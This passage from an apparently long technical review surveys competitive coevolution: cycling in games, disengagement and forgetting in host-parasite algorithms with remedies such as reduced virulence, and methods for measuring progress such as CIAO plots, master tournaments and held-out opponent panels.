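In nine games, including small versions of Go and Hex, the largest clusters appeared at middling strength. Games that theorists invented for study often followed a different pattern. In Blotto, for example, where players secretly divide their forces among several battlefields, the clusters kept growing with strength.

The sampling may have produced part of the narrow tip. In a small game, programs that search to the end make no random choices, so many of them play identically, and the researchers removed the duplicates. The sample for StarCraft II, a strategy video game, has a different problem. Its strategies came from the training of AlphaStar, a DeepMind system. Later players in that training learned to beat earlier ones, so the earliest players look as if they were designed to lose. Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that the StarCraft II result describes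 the players this training produced, and not necessarily the game itself.

Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, looked for the same shape in over a billion online games between people. They grouped players by rating and treated each group as one strategy. Cluster size and the number of three-way cycles peaked at ratings of about 1300 to 1700, where most players are. They suggest players get stuck there because they have to learn to counter many different styles.

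Their method makes this explanation doubtful. A rating group contains people with many styles, so a cycle among groups is not a cycle among styles. Where the data contained no games between two groups, the researchers filled in the result the ratings predicted. Results predicted from ratings cannot form cycles, so cycles are least likely to appear at the extremes, where there are few players. The peak may therefore reflect the amount of data as well as the nature of chess. *JiangJun* (2023), a study of Xiangqi (Chinese chess), also found the most cycling at middling ratings, but it too grouped human players by rating.

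Bertrand and colleagues instead compared individual players, using 4.7 million online chess games between highly rated players. The results were fully transitive once they kept only pairs who had met more than 80 times. Tournament results from StarCraft II looked less transitive, even among pairs with more than 200 contests. The chess result agrees with the idea that cycles are rare among the strongest players, but without weaker players for comparison, it cannot confirm that cycles are more common at middling skill.

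### When winning guarantees improvement

In a fully transitive game, the line keeps improving as long as each newcomer beats the previous champion. In a game with types, whether this holds depends on the size of the cyclic part. In the example, a newcomer can gain at most 3 points from its type, so a winner can be weaker in skill than the champion it beat, though by less than 3 points. If the advantage were half a point and skills were whole numbers, no winner could be less skilled than its predecessor, but the line might still cycle through types at the same skill. Even with the 3-point advantage, every replacement would be more skilled if newcomers had to win by more than 3 points.

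Small steps help if they keep a newcomer's type close to its predecessor's. When one rock player replaces another, the winner is always the more skilled player. But small steps do not help if type and skill change equally slowly, or if there is no skill to gain. In the matching-alleles model, the populations cycled even though the shares of host and parasite types changed by only a few percentage points per generation.

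Varied opponents offer a third safeguard. Suppose a newcomer has to beat each of (10, rock), (9, paper) and (8, scissors). Whatever its type, one of them has a 3-point advantage over it, which it can overcome only with skill. It needs a skill of at least 12 as paper, 13 as rock or 14 as scissors. If it only has to beat the three on average, its gains and losses from type cancel out and it needs a skill above 9. This excludes (7, rock), but the winner may be no more skilled than the best existing player.

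Czarnecki and colleagues prove a general version of this argument. If the training opponents include a complete Nash cluster, any newcomer that beats all the opponents belongs to a stronger cluster. They infer that choosing the weakest newcomer that beats the previous generation can help, because training then covers one cluster after another. They also tested the effect of variety in their sampled games, requiring only that a newcomer beat the population on average and picking the weakest player that qualified. Small populations cycled in all the real games. Above a certain population size, training reached the strongest strategies in almost all of them. No population was large enough in a purely cyclic game, and a single opponent was enough in a purely transitive one.

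Designers usually cannot calculate the required size in advance, because that would require working through the entire game. If the spinning-top picture is right, a system that starts strong, for example by imitating experts, needs fewer opponents because it begins above the widest part. The guarantee also assumes that the search can find a newcomer that meets the requirement. If it can find (9, paper) but not (12, paper), the strict rule prevents a decline, but the race stops.

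## Disengagement and forgetting in coevolutionary algorithms

Coevolving programs can stop improving, or get worse, even in a game without cycles, where the stronger player always wins. Selection works only when some individuals succeed more than others, and a race between two populations can leave the individuals within a population equally successful.

### A basic algorithm and its early success

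The usual algorithm has two populations, which computer scientists often call hosts and parasites. The hosts are candidate solutions to a problem, and the parasites are tests. Both populations start out random, or nearly so, and the algorithm then repeats four steps:

1. Each host meets one or more parasites.
2. A host scores for every test it passes, and a parasite scores for every failure it causes.
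3. In each population, the individuals with the highest scores become parents.
4. The algorithm copies the parents with small random changes, sometimes combining two of them, until both populations are back to full size.

The method became popular after Hillis (1990) reported success with sorting networks in *Co-Evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*. A sorting network is a fixed series of comparisons that puts a list of numbers in order. Each comparison looks at two positions and swaps the numbers there if the larger one comes first. Four numbers can be sorted by comparing positions 2 and 3, then 1 and 4, 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and finally 2 and 3 again. Without the last comparison, the network still sorts 3, 1, 4, 2 but turns 1, 3, 4, 2 into 1, 3, 2, 4, so the second list is the better test because it reveals the flaw.

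Hillis wanted networks that sort 16 numbers in few comparisons. The best one known used 60. He first evolved 65,536 networks against random lists, and the best result used 65 comparisons. After a few generations, nearly every network passed most of the tests, so the tests did little to distinguish better networks from worse ones. He then let the tests evolve too. Each parasite was a set of 10 to 20 lists, and it scored a point for every list that the network at its location failed to sort. With evolving tests, the best network used 61 comparisons.

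Hillis gives two reasons for the improvement. Evolved tests concentrated on the networks' weaknesses, so a few tests were enough. They also stopped the population from settling on a flawed design, because tests that exposed the flaw multiplied once the design became common. The networks did have a head start, since each began with 32 comparisons that most of the best known networks share.

Unlike most coevolutionary problems, this one also has a complete test, which provides an absolute standard. A network that sorts every list of zeros and ones sorts every other list as well, so 2¹⁶, or 65,536, lists are enough to test a 16-number network.

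### When every contest has the same result

Hillis's random tests became too easy, but evolved tests can become too hard because finding a list that a network fails to sort is usually easier, at least at first, than building a better network.

The simplest number game, in which the larger number wins, shows what happens then. Four hosts have strengths of 10, 20, 30 and 40, and five parasites have strengths of 15, 25, 35, 45 and 55. Every host plays every parasite. Parasites 45 and 55 beat all four hosts, so they become the parents of the next generation. We can assume their offspring are exact copies.

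| Host | Wins in the first generation | Wins against copies of 45 and 55 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 1 | 0 |
| 30 | 2 | 0 |
| 40 | 3 | 0 |

In the first generation, the scores rank the hosts correctly. But this ranking depends on parasites 15, 25 and 35, which each lose to at least one host and so leave no offspring. In the second generation, every host scores 0 and every parasite scores 4. The populations are now disengaged, so host 40 is no more likely to reproduce than host 10, and both populations drift at random.

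In the doctoral thesis *Rules of Engagement*, Cartlidge (2004) distinguishes full disengagement from a milder form. In full disengagement, no sample of the current opponents would reveal a difference between individuals. In the milder form, individuals tie only because of the opponents they happened to meet.

Cartlidge studied disengagement with 25 hosts and 25 parasites. Each was a string of 100 digits, all zeros at the start, and its strength was the number of ones. Individuals met five random opponents per generation. Cartlidge gave the parasites an advantage by biasing mutation, so that a mutated digit became a one 75 per cent of the time in parasites and 50 per cent in hosts. In a typical run, performance came close to the maximum of 100 between generations 100 and 150, but then the populations disengaged, briefly at first and later for some 250 generations. The hosts fell to about 50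 ones and the parasites to about 75. With a mutation bias of 90 per cent, the typical run disengaged within 50 generations and never recovered. Larger populations and more opponents made disengagement less likely but did not rule it out.

### Rewarding parasites that sometimes lose

Cartlidge and Seth Bullock's remedy is reduced virulence, named after the harm that a parasite does to its host. It gives the most offspring to parasites that win often, but not always. A parasite's fitness is:

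f(x) = 2x/λ − x²/λ²

Here x is the parasite's score divided by the highest score of any parasite in that generation. Fitness reaches its maximum of 1 when x equals λ, a number between 0.5 and 1. If λ is 0.75, a parasite with three quarters of the best score has a fitness of 1, while the best scorer has a fitness of 2/0.75 − 1/0.75², or about 0.89.

The table applies the formula to the first generation of the example. With λ = 1, the parasites with the most wins are the fittest, as in the standard algorithm.

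| Parasite | Wins | x | Fitness, λ = 1 | Fitness, λ = 0.75 | Fitness, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 25 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 1 |
| 35 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 45 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.89 | 0 |
| 55 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.89 | 0 |

With λ = 0.75, parasite 35 is the fittest. Only host 40 can beat it, so copies of parasite 35 will continue to give host 40 an advantage.

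In Cartlidge's typical runs, setting λ to 0.75 from the start kept the populations engaged throughout, even with the 90 per cent bias. It did not re-engage populations that had already disengaged, because once every parasite wins every contest, x is 1 for all of them and the formula gives them equal fitness whatever the value of λ. The populations can then re-engage only by chance, though a lower λ makes them more likely to stay engaged afterwards.

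Milder parasites also put less pressure on the hosts. Cartlidge measured this effect by evolving a single population against itself, which rules out disengagement. The population averaged 99 ones with λ = 1, 95 with λ = 0.75 and 75 with λ = 0.5. Two versions that raised λ automatically when scores were well spread out also reached 99.

In a harder test, Cartlidge evolved sorting networks of 45 comparisons for lists of 13 numbers, running each setting 30 times and checking the results against all possible inputs. Reduced virulence clearly beat standard coevolution in small populations, but the difference shrank as populations grew. When individuals could meet anywhere in the population, standard coevolution did no better than random tests until each population had 100 members. Disengagement can therefore cancel the advantage that Hillis found. Adjusting λ automatically did not improve results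 further on this problem.

We can also reward parasites directly for telling hosts apart. Miconi and Channon, in *The N-Strikes-Out Algorithm*, credit this approach to Sevan Ficici and Jordan Pollack. A simple version scores each parasite by the number of host pairs in which it beats one host and loses to the other. A parasite that beats k of n hosts scores k(n − k), so the five parasites in the example score 3, 4, 3, 0 and 0.

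These scores are proportional to the fitness values for λ = 0.5. If the best parasite beats every host, x equals k/n, and the formula becomes 4x(1 − x), which is proportional to k(n − k). The two methods differ when no parasite beats every host. For example, if the best parasite beat only two of the four hosts, reduced virulence with λ = 0.5 would give the highest score to a parasite with one win, while counting pairs would still give it to one with two. Cartlidge prefers reduced virulence because it usually takes less computation and λ can be adjusted to the problem.

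Counting the pairs of hosts that each parasite separates also fails after full disengagement, because no remaining parasite separates any. Josh Bongard and Hod Lipson therefore save tests that are currently too difficult and use them again later.

### Comparing the losers with each other

Miconi and Channon's algorithm removes any individual that has suffered N defeats and replaces it with a new one. In the first version for two species, members of one species competed directly with members of the other. One species soon won every contest, so all members of the other collected defeats at the same rate and the populations disengaged. Their later remedy works even when one side loses every contest.

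Miconi and Channon then changed what counts as a defeat. Two members of species A, A1 and A2, each face the same opponent, B1, and whichever scores worse is counted as defeated, even if both lost to B1. Suppose the contest is for a box, and B1 finishes one metre from it both times, while A1 finishes three metres away and A2 finishes five metres away. Both lose to B1, but A2 is counted as defeated because it lost by more.

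This need not double the number of contests. Once A2 has played B1, the algorithm picks B2, has it play A2, and compares its result against A2 with B1's. It then returns to species A in the same way, so each comparison usually needs only one new contest.

Miconi and Channon tested the method on simulated creatures made of jointed blocks that compete for a box, a task Karl Sims introduced. In Sims's algorithm, every creature plays the current best member of the other species, so creatures of the same species also face a common opponent. Miconi and Channon believe this is why Sims's algorithm did not disengage in their experiments.

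In the first comparison, their algorithm with N = 2 beat Sims's by a wide margin. After they made selection harsher, as in Sims's original version, his algorithm produced good creatures sooner, and theirs caught up only late in the runs. Which algorithm did better depended on the settings, so the experiment does not show that theirs finds better creatures, although its progress was steadier.

The method also needs graded scores. In the number game, a contest has only a winner and a loser, so hosts 10 and 40 both lose to parasite 45 and still tie. Even with graded scores, learning to lose by less may not lead to winning.

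### Disengagement as extinction

Miconi and Channon argue that we should expect disengagement in coevolution. In nature, a lineage that can no longer beat any opponent dies out, and Van Valen's hypothesis holds that species routinely fail to keep up and go extinct. An algorithm refills both populations every generation, so the losing side survives and drifts. On this view, a programmer who wants to prevent disengagement should not copy nature too closely. Comparing members of one species with each other removes the competition between species that leads to extinctions.

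Cartlidge agrees that disengagement between two natural species would probably drive at least one of them extinct. The phage that disappeared after nearly all *Variovorax* bacteria had become resistant fits this description. But a species that loses its struggle in one place may survive elsewhere, or live on other hosts or prey. Cartlidge also cites fossil evidence that predators that chase prey over long distances lagged behind hoofed animals for much of the past 60 million years. This suggests some disengagement, yet both kinds of animal still exist. Disengaged populations in a computer can also sometimes re-engage, which is impossible once a species is extinct.

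Cartlidge draws a different lesson about copying nature, which is that reduced virulence imitates a natural result but not its cause. The myxoma virus killed more than 99 per cent of infected rabbits when it was new to Australia, but milder strains later became common because a rabbit that dies quickly has less time to pass the virus on. In the algorithm, milder parasites spread because the programmer gives extra offspring to those that sometimes lose.

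### Forgetting without cycles

When selection stops, mutation begins to destroy what earlier generations gained. In Cartlidge's number game, each digit has a 3 per cent chance of mutating per generation, and a mutated host digit is equally likely to become a one or a zero. Without selection, the expected number of ones after t generations is:

n(t) = 50 + (n₀ − 50) × 0.97ᵗ

The number at the start is n₀. For parasites with the 75 per cent bias, 75 replaces 50. If both sides start with 95 ones, the formula gives:

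| Generations without selection | Ones in a host | Ones in a parasite |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95 | 95 |
| 25 | 71 | 84 |
| 50 | 60 | 79 |
| 100 | 52 | 76 |

After 100 generations, the hosts have lost almost all the gains from selection, which agrees with the levels Cartlidge observed. Intransitivity cannot have caused this loss, because the larger number always wins in this game.

Mutation can wear away an ability that current opponents don't test, because having or losing it makes no difference against them. In a cycle, selection removes the ability because types without it do better against current opponents. The two processes can combine if parasites stop exploiting a weakness, hosts lose their defence against it, and the parasites then exploit it again. Watson and Pollack (2001), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*, found that features of a contest other than intransitivity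 can cause oscillation and failure on their own.

Forgetting can follow even complete success. Once every host network sorts every list, all parasites score zero and their lists drift towards ones that are easier to sort. Flawed networks can then pass the tests and spread. Cartlidge calls the first stage asymmetrical disengagement because selection still acts on the networks but no longer on the lists.

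Forgetting also explains the over-specialised solvers in Watson and Pollack's number game. Cartlidge illustrates over-specialisation with a population of tennis players whose opponents have slow reactions. Hitting harder wins points, so the players gain power but lose agility, accuracy and stamina, and an all-round player could beat them. This failure may be common outside invented games, since Bucci and Pollack's *Focusing versus Intransitivity* shows mathematically that a large class of coevolutionary problems closely resembles the number games.

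### Mediocre stable states

Two populations can also settle into poor play that gives both acceptable scores. If all chess players in both populations deliberately lose when playing black, everyone wins half of their games, a record that good players could also have.

Cartlidge built a coin-tossing game that can get stuck in this way. Hosts and parasites are strings of 100 letters, each H or T. The parasite tosses a coin weighted towards its more common letter. With 50 of each the coin is fair, and with 60 Hs it lands on heads about 95 per cent of the time. If the coin lands on heads, the host must have an H in at least 30 of the places where the parasite has one. The same rule applies to Ts after tails.

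Against a parasite with 50 of each letter, a host with only Hs always wins after heads and loses after tails. A generalist that matches 35 of the parasite's Hs and 35 of its Ts wins either way, but is harder to evolve.

Cartlidge tested each of two kinds of parasite scoring with and without resource sharing, a method for keeping a population varied. Resource sharing divides one point per opponent equally among the individuals that beat it. The only host to beat a parasite receives the whole point, while ten hosts that beat the same parasite receive a tenth each. The table describes typical runs.

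| | Standard scoring (λ = 1) | Reduced virulence (λ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Without resource sharing | Hosts cycle between the two specialities and sometimes disengage | Hosts become generalists |
| With resource sharing | Half the hosts specialise in H and half in T, permanently | Hosts split into two groups, then become generalists |

With standard scoring and resource sharing, the hosts win about half of their contests, but each one loses whenever chance goes against it. The parasites stay close to an even mix of letters because, according to Cartlidge, one of the two groups would beat any that became predictable. Reduced virulence breaks the stalemate by favouring parasites that win half as often as the best one, which draws the parasites away from an even mix.

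Variety alone therefore does not guarantee progress. It does not guarantee engagement either, because a varied population of parasites may still beat every host.

### Neighbours on a grid

Hillis placed his networks and tests on a grid, ran each network only on the tests at its own location, and mated it with nearby networks. Later experiments suggest that this arrangement matters.

In *A comparison of evolutionary and coevolutionary search*, Pagie and Mitchell used the task of determining which digit is in the majority in a row of 149 cells, each 0 or 1. Every cell repeatedly updates itself according to its own state and those of its three neighbours on each side. The hosts are updating rules, which succeed if all cells end up showing the digit that was in the majority in the starting row. The parasites are the starting rows.

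They report that in earlier work by Pagie and Paulien Hogeweg, the same kind of system oscillated when the researchers continually mixed individuals across the grid. In such oscillations, the populations alternate between rows of mostly 0s with rules that always answer 0, and rows of mostly 1s with rules that always answer 1. Without mixing, good rules evolved. In a mixed population, one type quickly displaces the others, while on an unmixed grid several types can survive in different places, which keeps the oscillation from lasting. However, some unmixed runs produced very varied populations of mediocre rules.

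Local contact can make disengagement worse. In Cartlidge's sorting experiments, reduced virulence beat standard scoring at every population size when individuals interacted only with neighbours on a grid. Without the grid, its advantage shrank in larger populations. Cartlidge attributes this to parasites on a grid meeting the same families of hosts for many generations, which lets them specialise in those hosts' weaknesses.

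Pagie and Mitchell compared coevolution with ordinary evolution, both on a 30 by 30 grid. Rules of the most sophisticated kind evolved in 86 of 100 runs when the rows coevolved with them, and in 2 of 100 when the rows were random. Many simpler rules treat a long block of 1s as a sign that 1s are in the majority. The coevolving rows came to include such a block among mostly 0s, which forced the rules to improve.

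The same pressure made the results less general. In a modified version, only the proportion of 1s in each row evolved, and the computer arranged the digits at random. Only 23 of 100 runs produced a sophisticated rule. But the best of these rules correctly classified an average of 80 per cent of random rows from outside the race, which had close to equal numbers of 0s and 1s, compared with 76 per cent for the best rules from the original version.

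## Measuring progress with ancestral opponents and tournaments

Pagie and Mitchell could grade their evolved rules on random rows because each row has a correct answer. Robots that chase each other can't be graded this way, so researchers save the champions of every generation and, after the race, make them play opponents from other generations. Biologists do much the same with frozen bacteria in time-shift experiments, but a computer keeps exact copies and can repeat any contest.

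### Filling in the payoff matrix

Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller introduced the first such method, the CIAO ("current individual versus ancestral opponent") plot, in 1995 for simulated pursuers and evaders. As Cartlidge and Bullock describe it, each generation's champion from population A plays the population B champions of its own generation and all earlier ones. Each result becomes a cell in a grid, and the more decisively A wins, the darker the cell. The cells form a triangle because no champion plays opponents from later generations. A run of N generations takes N(N + 1)/2 contests, or 125,250 for 500 generations.

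In Nolfi and Floreano's master tournament, every A champion plays every B champion, which takes N² contests, or 250,000 for the same run. Miconi and Channon point out that the resulting square consists of two CIAO triangles joined along the diagonal, one showing how A does against B's past champions and the other how B does against A's.

### Four races on a five-by-five grid

The table below shows master tournaments for four invented races, each five generations long. Each group of five letters is one row of a grid and shows an A champion's results against B0 through B4, in order: W for a win, D for a draw and L for a loss.

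| | Steady progress | Cycling | Forgetting | Disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | D L L L L | D L W D L | D L L L L | D L L L L |
| A1 | W D L L L | W D L W D | W D L L L | W D L L L |
| A2 | W W D L L | L W D L W | W W D L L | W W L L L |
| A3 | W W W D L | D L W D L | D W W D L | W D L L L |
| A4 | W W W W D | W D L W D | L W W W D | W L L L L |

In the first race, the stronger player wins and both sides gain one point of strength per generation. In the second, both sides play rock, then paper, then scissors, then rock and paper again.

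In the third race, the A champions guard against attacks by the B champions. B0 attacks from the right with strength 1, and the later B champions attack from the left with strengths 2, 3, 4 and 5. The A champions strengthen their left guard from 1 to 5 to match. Their right guard rises from 1 to 2, stays there for a generation, then falls to 1 and then to 0, because no B champion attacks from the right any more.

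In the fourth race, the stronger player wins again. A's strengths are 2, 4, 5, 4 and 3, and B's are 2, 4, 9, 8 and 8. B pulls far ahead in the third generation, and from then on A drifts.

To see whether A has improved, we read down a column, where A changes but the opponent stays the same. With steady progress, every column goes from losses through a draw to wins without reversing. In the cycling race, the B0 column is D W L D W, so A keeps gaining and losing the same ability. Each new column shifts this sequence down one place, producing stripes parallel to the diagonal.

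Forgetting is harder to spot. Most of that grid looks like steady progress, but the B0 column is D W W D L because A learned to beat B0 and then lost the ability. In a disengaged race, the grid has a solid block of identical results. A loses every contest with B2, B3 and B4, so those three columns don't show which A champion is better.

The diagonal would have revealed only the disengagement, since the other three races consist of five draws between contemporaries.

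Some readings remain uncertain even with the whole grid. A falling column may be the first part of a long cycle, because if the forgetting race went on, B might attack from the right again and A might relearn its defence. A solid block of losses can hide improvement, because A may be losing by less each time. Plotting the margin instead of the result would show this. Once a population disengages, its "champion" is an arbitrary member.

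### Tartan patterns

Cliff and Miller expected the plot of a progressing run to change smoothly from dark to light, and the plot of a cycling run to show diagonal bands. Cartlidge and Bullock found 22 such plots in the literature, and none had regular bands. Eight changed smoothly, four were almost uniform, and ten showed an irregular patchwork of lines and rectangles resembling tartan.

The rectangles come from periods when each side's strategy stays the same. If A's champions play the same way for 14 generations and B's for 10, the 140 cells where those periods cross all have the same shade. A new strategy on either side starts a new rectangle. Nolfi and Floreano interpreted such patterns in their robot experiments as support for cycling.

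To check that interpretation, Cartlidge and Bullock drew plots for their rock-paper-scissors players, whose behaviour they could inspect. The simplest players chose moves using probabilities that mutation could change gradually. They cycled regularly and produced the bands. The researchers then replaced the probabilities with small machines, in which the opponent's last move determines what the player does next. Mutations to these machines usually had no effect or a large one. The populations still cycled, but irregularly, and the plot was tartan. The cycles were irregular because a population sometimes had to wait a long time for the right mutation. At one point, the best B player was playing paper and A took 14 generations to find scissors.

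In a third experiment, they kept the machines but let every player reproduce with equal probability, whatever its score. The populations drifted at random, and the plot again showed a tartan pattern. This pattern can therefore come from irregular cycling or from no selection.

Cartlidge and Bullock expect irregular cycles to be much more common than regular ones, because finding a counter-strategy usually takes an unpredictable amount of time. Another simulation fits this explanation. It contained three strains of bacteria, each of which beat one of the others and lost to the third. All three were always present somewhere on the grid, so no strain had to wait for a mutation, and a plot for one small patch showed clear diagonal bands.

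They suggest drawing an event plot alongside the CIAO plot. The researcher picks a few recognisable events, such as "A's champion mostly plays paper" and "B's champion mostly plays rock", and marks the generations in which each happens. In the irregular cycle, B's rock was always followed by A's paper, although on two of eight occasions A turned to paper without it. Under random drift, the events came in no particular order. The method requires knowing which events matter, which is easy in rock-paper-scissors but much harder for a robot with a neural network.

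### Playing fewer contests

Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen's dominance tournament avoids most of the contests in a full tournament. The champion of the first generation becomes the first dominant strategy. A later champion joins the list only if it beats every dominant strategy before it. With two populations, it must beat every dominant strategy from the other population. The result is a row of ticks along a time axis, one for each new dominant strategy. If a 500-generation run with one population produced 15 of them, the tournament would take at most 7,500 contests.

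We can try this on the line of champions that declined from (10, rock) to (7, rock). (10, rock) starts the list, and (9, paper) joins because it beats (10, rock). (8, scissors) beats (9, paper) but loses to (10, rock), so it is not added. (7, rock) loses to both champions on the list, so it is not added either. The list stops growing after two champions, which correctly suggests that the line is not making progress.

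However, the list is a poor record of skill. (9, paper) joined although it is less skilled than its predecessor, while a newcomer at (11, scissors) would lose to (10, rock) and stay out despite being more skilled than every member. The list also doesn't show why ticks stop, because cycling, disengagement and a finished search all leave the same gap. Miconi and Channon similarly object that the method discards a lot of information and that nobody knows how well the ticks follow the overall course of a run.

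They prefer to sample contests from across the whole square matrix. They take about every tenth champion from a 500-generation run and play a master tournament among those, which needs 2,500 contests instead of 250,000. This coarse-grained matrix hides short-term changes, and a cycle of exactly ten generations would disappear, as it would in pond mud sampled once per cycle. The matrix still shows long-term trends and is easier to read than the full one.

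One of their matrices comes from their creatures that fight over a box. Around generation 110, population 2 had a champion that could beat every sampled champion of population 1, including those from later generations. Ten generations later, a newcomer had replaced it by getting even closer to the box against the current opponent. Population 1 soon took the lead with champions that beat the newcomer but would have lost to the discarded champion.

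Miconi and Channon call this over-specialisation and distinguish it from "confusion", in which a new kind of opponent upsets the ranking within a population. Selection then promotes whichever member happens to lose least badly to that opponent, even if it does poorly against everyone else. Both appear in the matrix as a champion that loses to opponents its predecessor could beat.

### Counting the whole population

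All these methods save only the best individual of each generation. *A Population-Differential Method of Monitoring Success and Failure in Coevolution* (Bader-Natal and Pollack) objects that this leaves out most of the information about the rest of the population, and that "best" can be defined in several ways. If the best of 20 players improves while the other 19 get worse, a table of champions suggests success even though a table of whole populations suggests failure. *Towards Metrics and Visualizations Sensitive to Coevolutionary Failures* (Bader-Natal and Pollack, 2005) includes a pair of tables that disagree in this way. The table of champions is enough for someone who wants a single strong program, but a population that is getting worse may not produce good champions for long.

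In their version, every member of one population (the candidates, C) plays every member of the other (the tests, T) for each pair of generations. A win counts 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1, and the cell P(Cᵢ, Tₖ) holds the average for candidate generation i against test generation k. They then reduce the table to one number per generation:

performance of Cᵢ = average over all saved Tₖ of sign[P(Cᵢ, Tₖ) − P(Cₒ, Tₖ)]

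Here o is the oldest generation still in memory, and the sign is 1, 0 or −1. The number is 1 if the newest candidates do better than the oldest against every saved generation of tests, and −1 if they do worse against all of them. The tests get a number in the same way, and the overall measure is the average of the two.

If we treat each champion in the four grids as a population of one, the overall measure in the last generation is 1 for steady progress and 0.6 for cycling, forgetting and disengagement. We therefore cannot tell the three failures apart from this value alone. Scoring the two sides separately distinguishes disengagement, where B scores 1 and A scores 0.2. Both sides score 0.6 in cycling and forgetting, so we need the curve over many generations to tell those two apart.

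Bader-Natal and Pollack warn that the result also depends on how many generations stay in memory. In the cycling grid, a memory of two generations always gives a measure of 1, which looks like constant progress, because each champion does better than its immediate predecessor. A memory of three always gives −1/3, which looks like constant decline. With a memory of four, the oldest and newest players are identical and the measure is 0, which looks like a standstill.

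Including every individual requires many contests. The table shows the formulas' results for a run of 500 generations with 50 individuals on each side, excluding the contests needed to find the champions.

| Method | Contests to run | Number |
|---|---|---|
| CIAO plot for one population | N(N + 1)/2 | 125,250 |
| Master tournament | N² | 250,000 |
| Coarse-grained matrix, every 10th generation | (N/10)² | 2,500 |
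| Whole populations, all generations | N² × 50 × 50 | 625 million |
| Whole populations, memory of the last 50 generations | (2 × 50N − 50²) × 50 × 50 | 119 million |
| Whole populations, every 10th generation | (N/10)² × 50 × 50 | 6.25 million |

If each contest took a second on one computer, the master tournament would take about three days, and comparing whole populations would take about 20 years.

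### Along the row or down the column

All the methods so far take their opponents from the run's own history, so they can establish historical progress at most, and even that depends on comparing the right cells.

Simione and Nolfi (2019), in *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*, saved predator and prey robots every 10,000 generations. They counted it as historical progress if robots did significantly better against old opponents than against current ones. In one kind of run, predators from generation 150,000 scored about 0.6 against prey from generation 10,000 and about 0.25 against prey from their own generation.

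But these two scores are in the same row of the grid. The predators are the same in both and only the prey differ, so the gap is evidence that the prey improved, and it would be there even if the predators had not changed since the beginning. The prey also did better against old predators than against current ones, which is evidence that the predators improved. Together, the results do suggest that both sides improved. The comparison is also unreliable over short intervals. In the cycling grid, every A champion from A1 onwards draws with its contemporary and beats the B champion just before it, although neither side improves.

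Their other test compares robots of different generations against the same opponents, those of generation 150,000. All but the last robots therefore face opponents from the future, which neither they nor their ancestors have met. Simione and Nolfi treat better results against these opponents as global progress. *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* more cautiously calls such results an indication of it. Future opponents still descend from the same ancestors as the old ones and may behave similarly.

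### Opponents from other races

A stronger test uses opponents from independent runs, which start from different random populations. The cross-test in *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* compares two training methods, 1 and 2. Each method produces N champion agents and N champion opponents, one of each from every run. The value for method 1 is:

c = (1/N²) Σᵢ Σⱼ F(Aᵢ¹ | Oⱼ²) − (1/N²) Σᵢ Σⱼ F(Aᵢ¹ | Oⱼ¹)

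F(Aᵢ¹ | Oⱼ²) is the performance of method 1's agent from run i against method 2's opponent from run j. The first average measures how well method 1's agents do against method 2's opponents, and the second measures how well they do against their own method's opponents. A positive c is supposed to mean that method 1 is better. The study used ten runs per method, so each average covers 100 pairings. These are not independent, because each champion appears in ten of them.

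This formula has the same problem as the comparison along a row, because the agents are identical in both averages. Suppose two methods produce these average scores for the predators:

| | Prey from method 1 | Prey from method 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Predators from method 1 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Predators from method 2 | 0.45 | 0.60 |

The predators of method 2 do better against both groups of prey, but c seems to favour those of method 1, for which it is 0.55 − 0.40 = 0.15. The value is positive because method 1 produced better prey. If a prey's score is 1 minus the predator's, c for these better prey is negative, at 0.55 − 0.60 = −0.05.

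The mix-up leads to crediting the wrong side unless one method is better at producing both species. The fix is to give both groups of agents the same opponents and compare down the column. The study also did this, by playing all 40 predators from its four methods against all 40 prey, and the same method came first for both species.

Held-out opponents apply this idea to a single run. Before looking at the results, the researcher sets aside a panel of champions from other runs, then tests each generation against it. Simione and Nolfi compare the panel to a validation set, the examples kept out of training in machine learning. The panel must not affect selection, and if the researcher keeps adjusting the algorithm until scores against the panel improve, the panel has become part of the training too.

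### A clean record at home

In this invented race, a defender wins if its guard on the attacked side is at least as strong as the attack. All five attackers in the defender's own run come from the left, with strengths of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. The held-out panel contains the last attacker from each of five other runs. Two attack from the left, with strengths of 3 and 6, and three from the right, with strengths of 1, 2 and 4.

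| Defender | Left guard | Right guard | Wins against the five attackers of its own run | Wins against the five held-out attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| A1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| A2 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| A3 | 8 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| A4 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 2 |

Measured only against opponents from its own run, the race appears to make steady progress. Each defender beats every attacker up to its own generation, one more than the previous defender beat. The CIAO plot would be a perfect triangle of wins, and a dominance tournament would record an advance in every generation. The test against future attackers also shows progress, since A3 loses to the last attacker and A4 beats it.

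On the held-out panel, however, the defenders improve until A2 and then get worse, because losing the right guard hurts them more than the left guard helps. A4 beats every attacker its own run produced, but it does worse on the panel than A0, which beat only one of those attackers.

The result depends on which attackers are in the panel. If all five held-out attackers had also come from the left, A4 would have won every contest. If all five had come from the right, even the useful progress up to A2 would have looked like decline. A panel should therefore include attackers from many runs, preferably some of them trained with a different method.

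Miconi and Channon found a milder version of this with their box-fighting creatures. They tested every sampled champion from two runs against the champions of the other populations, for a maximum of 150 wins. In one run, several champions of population 2 had beaten every sampled opponent in their own run. Of these, the champions from around generations 340 and 360 also won nearly 150 contests in the wider test, but those from around generations 110 and 280 to 300 won far fewer.

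After roughly the first 100 generations, the champions of population 1 in the first run did far better in the wider test than those in the second run. Yet none of them had beaten every opponent sampled from their own run, as some of the second run's champions had. Their record was less impressive because their opponents, the champions of population 2 in the first run, were among the strongest creatures in either run.

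## Archives of past opponents and the predator-prey robot experiments

Selection in an arms race rewards success against current opponents, so players can lose abilities that only earlier opponents tested. A programmer can counter this by storing old opponents and making new players face them too. How well this works depends on which opponents the programmer stores and on what the final player is for.

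### Rosin and Belew's hall of fame

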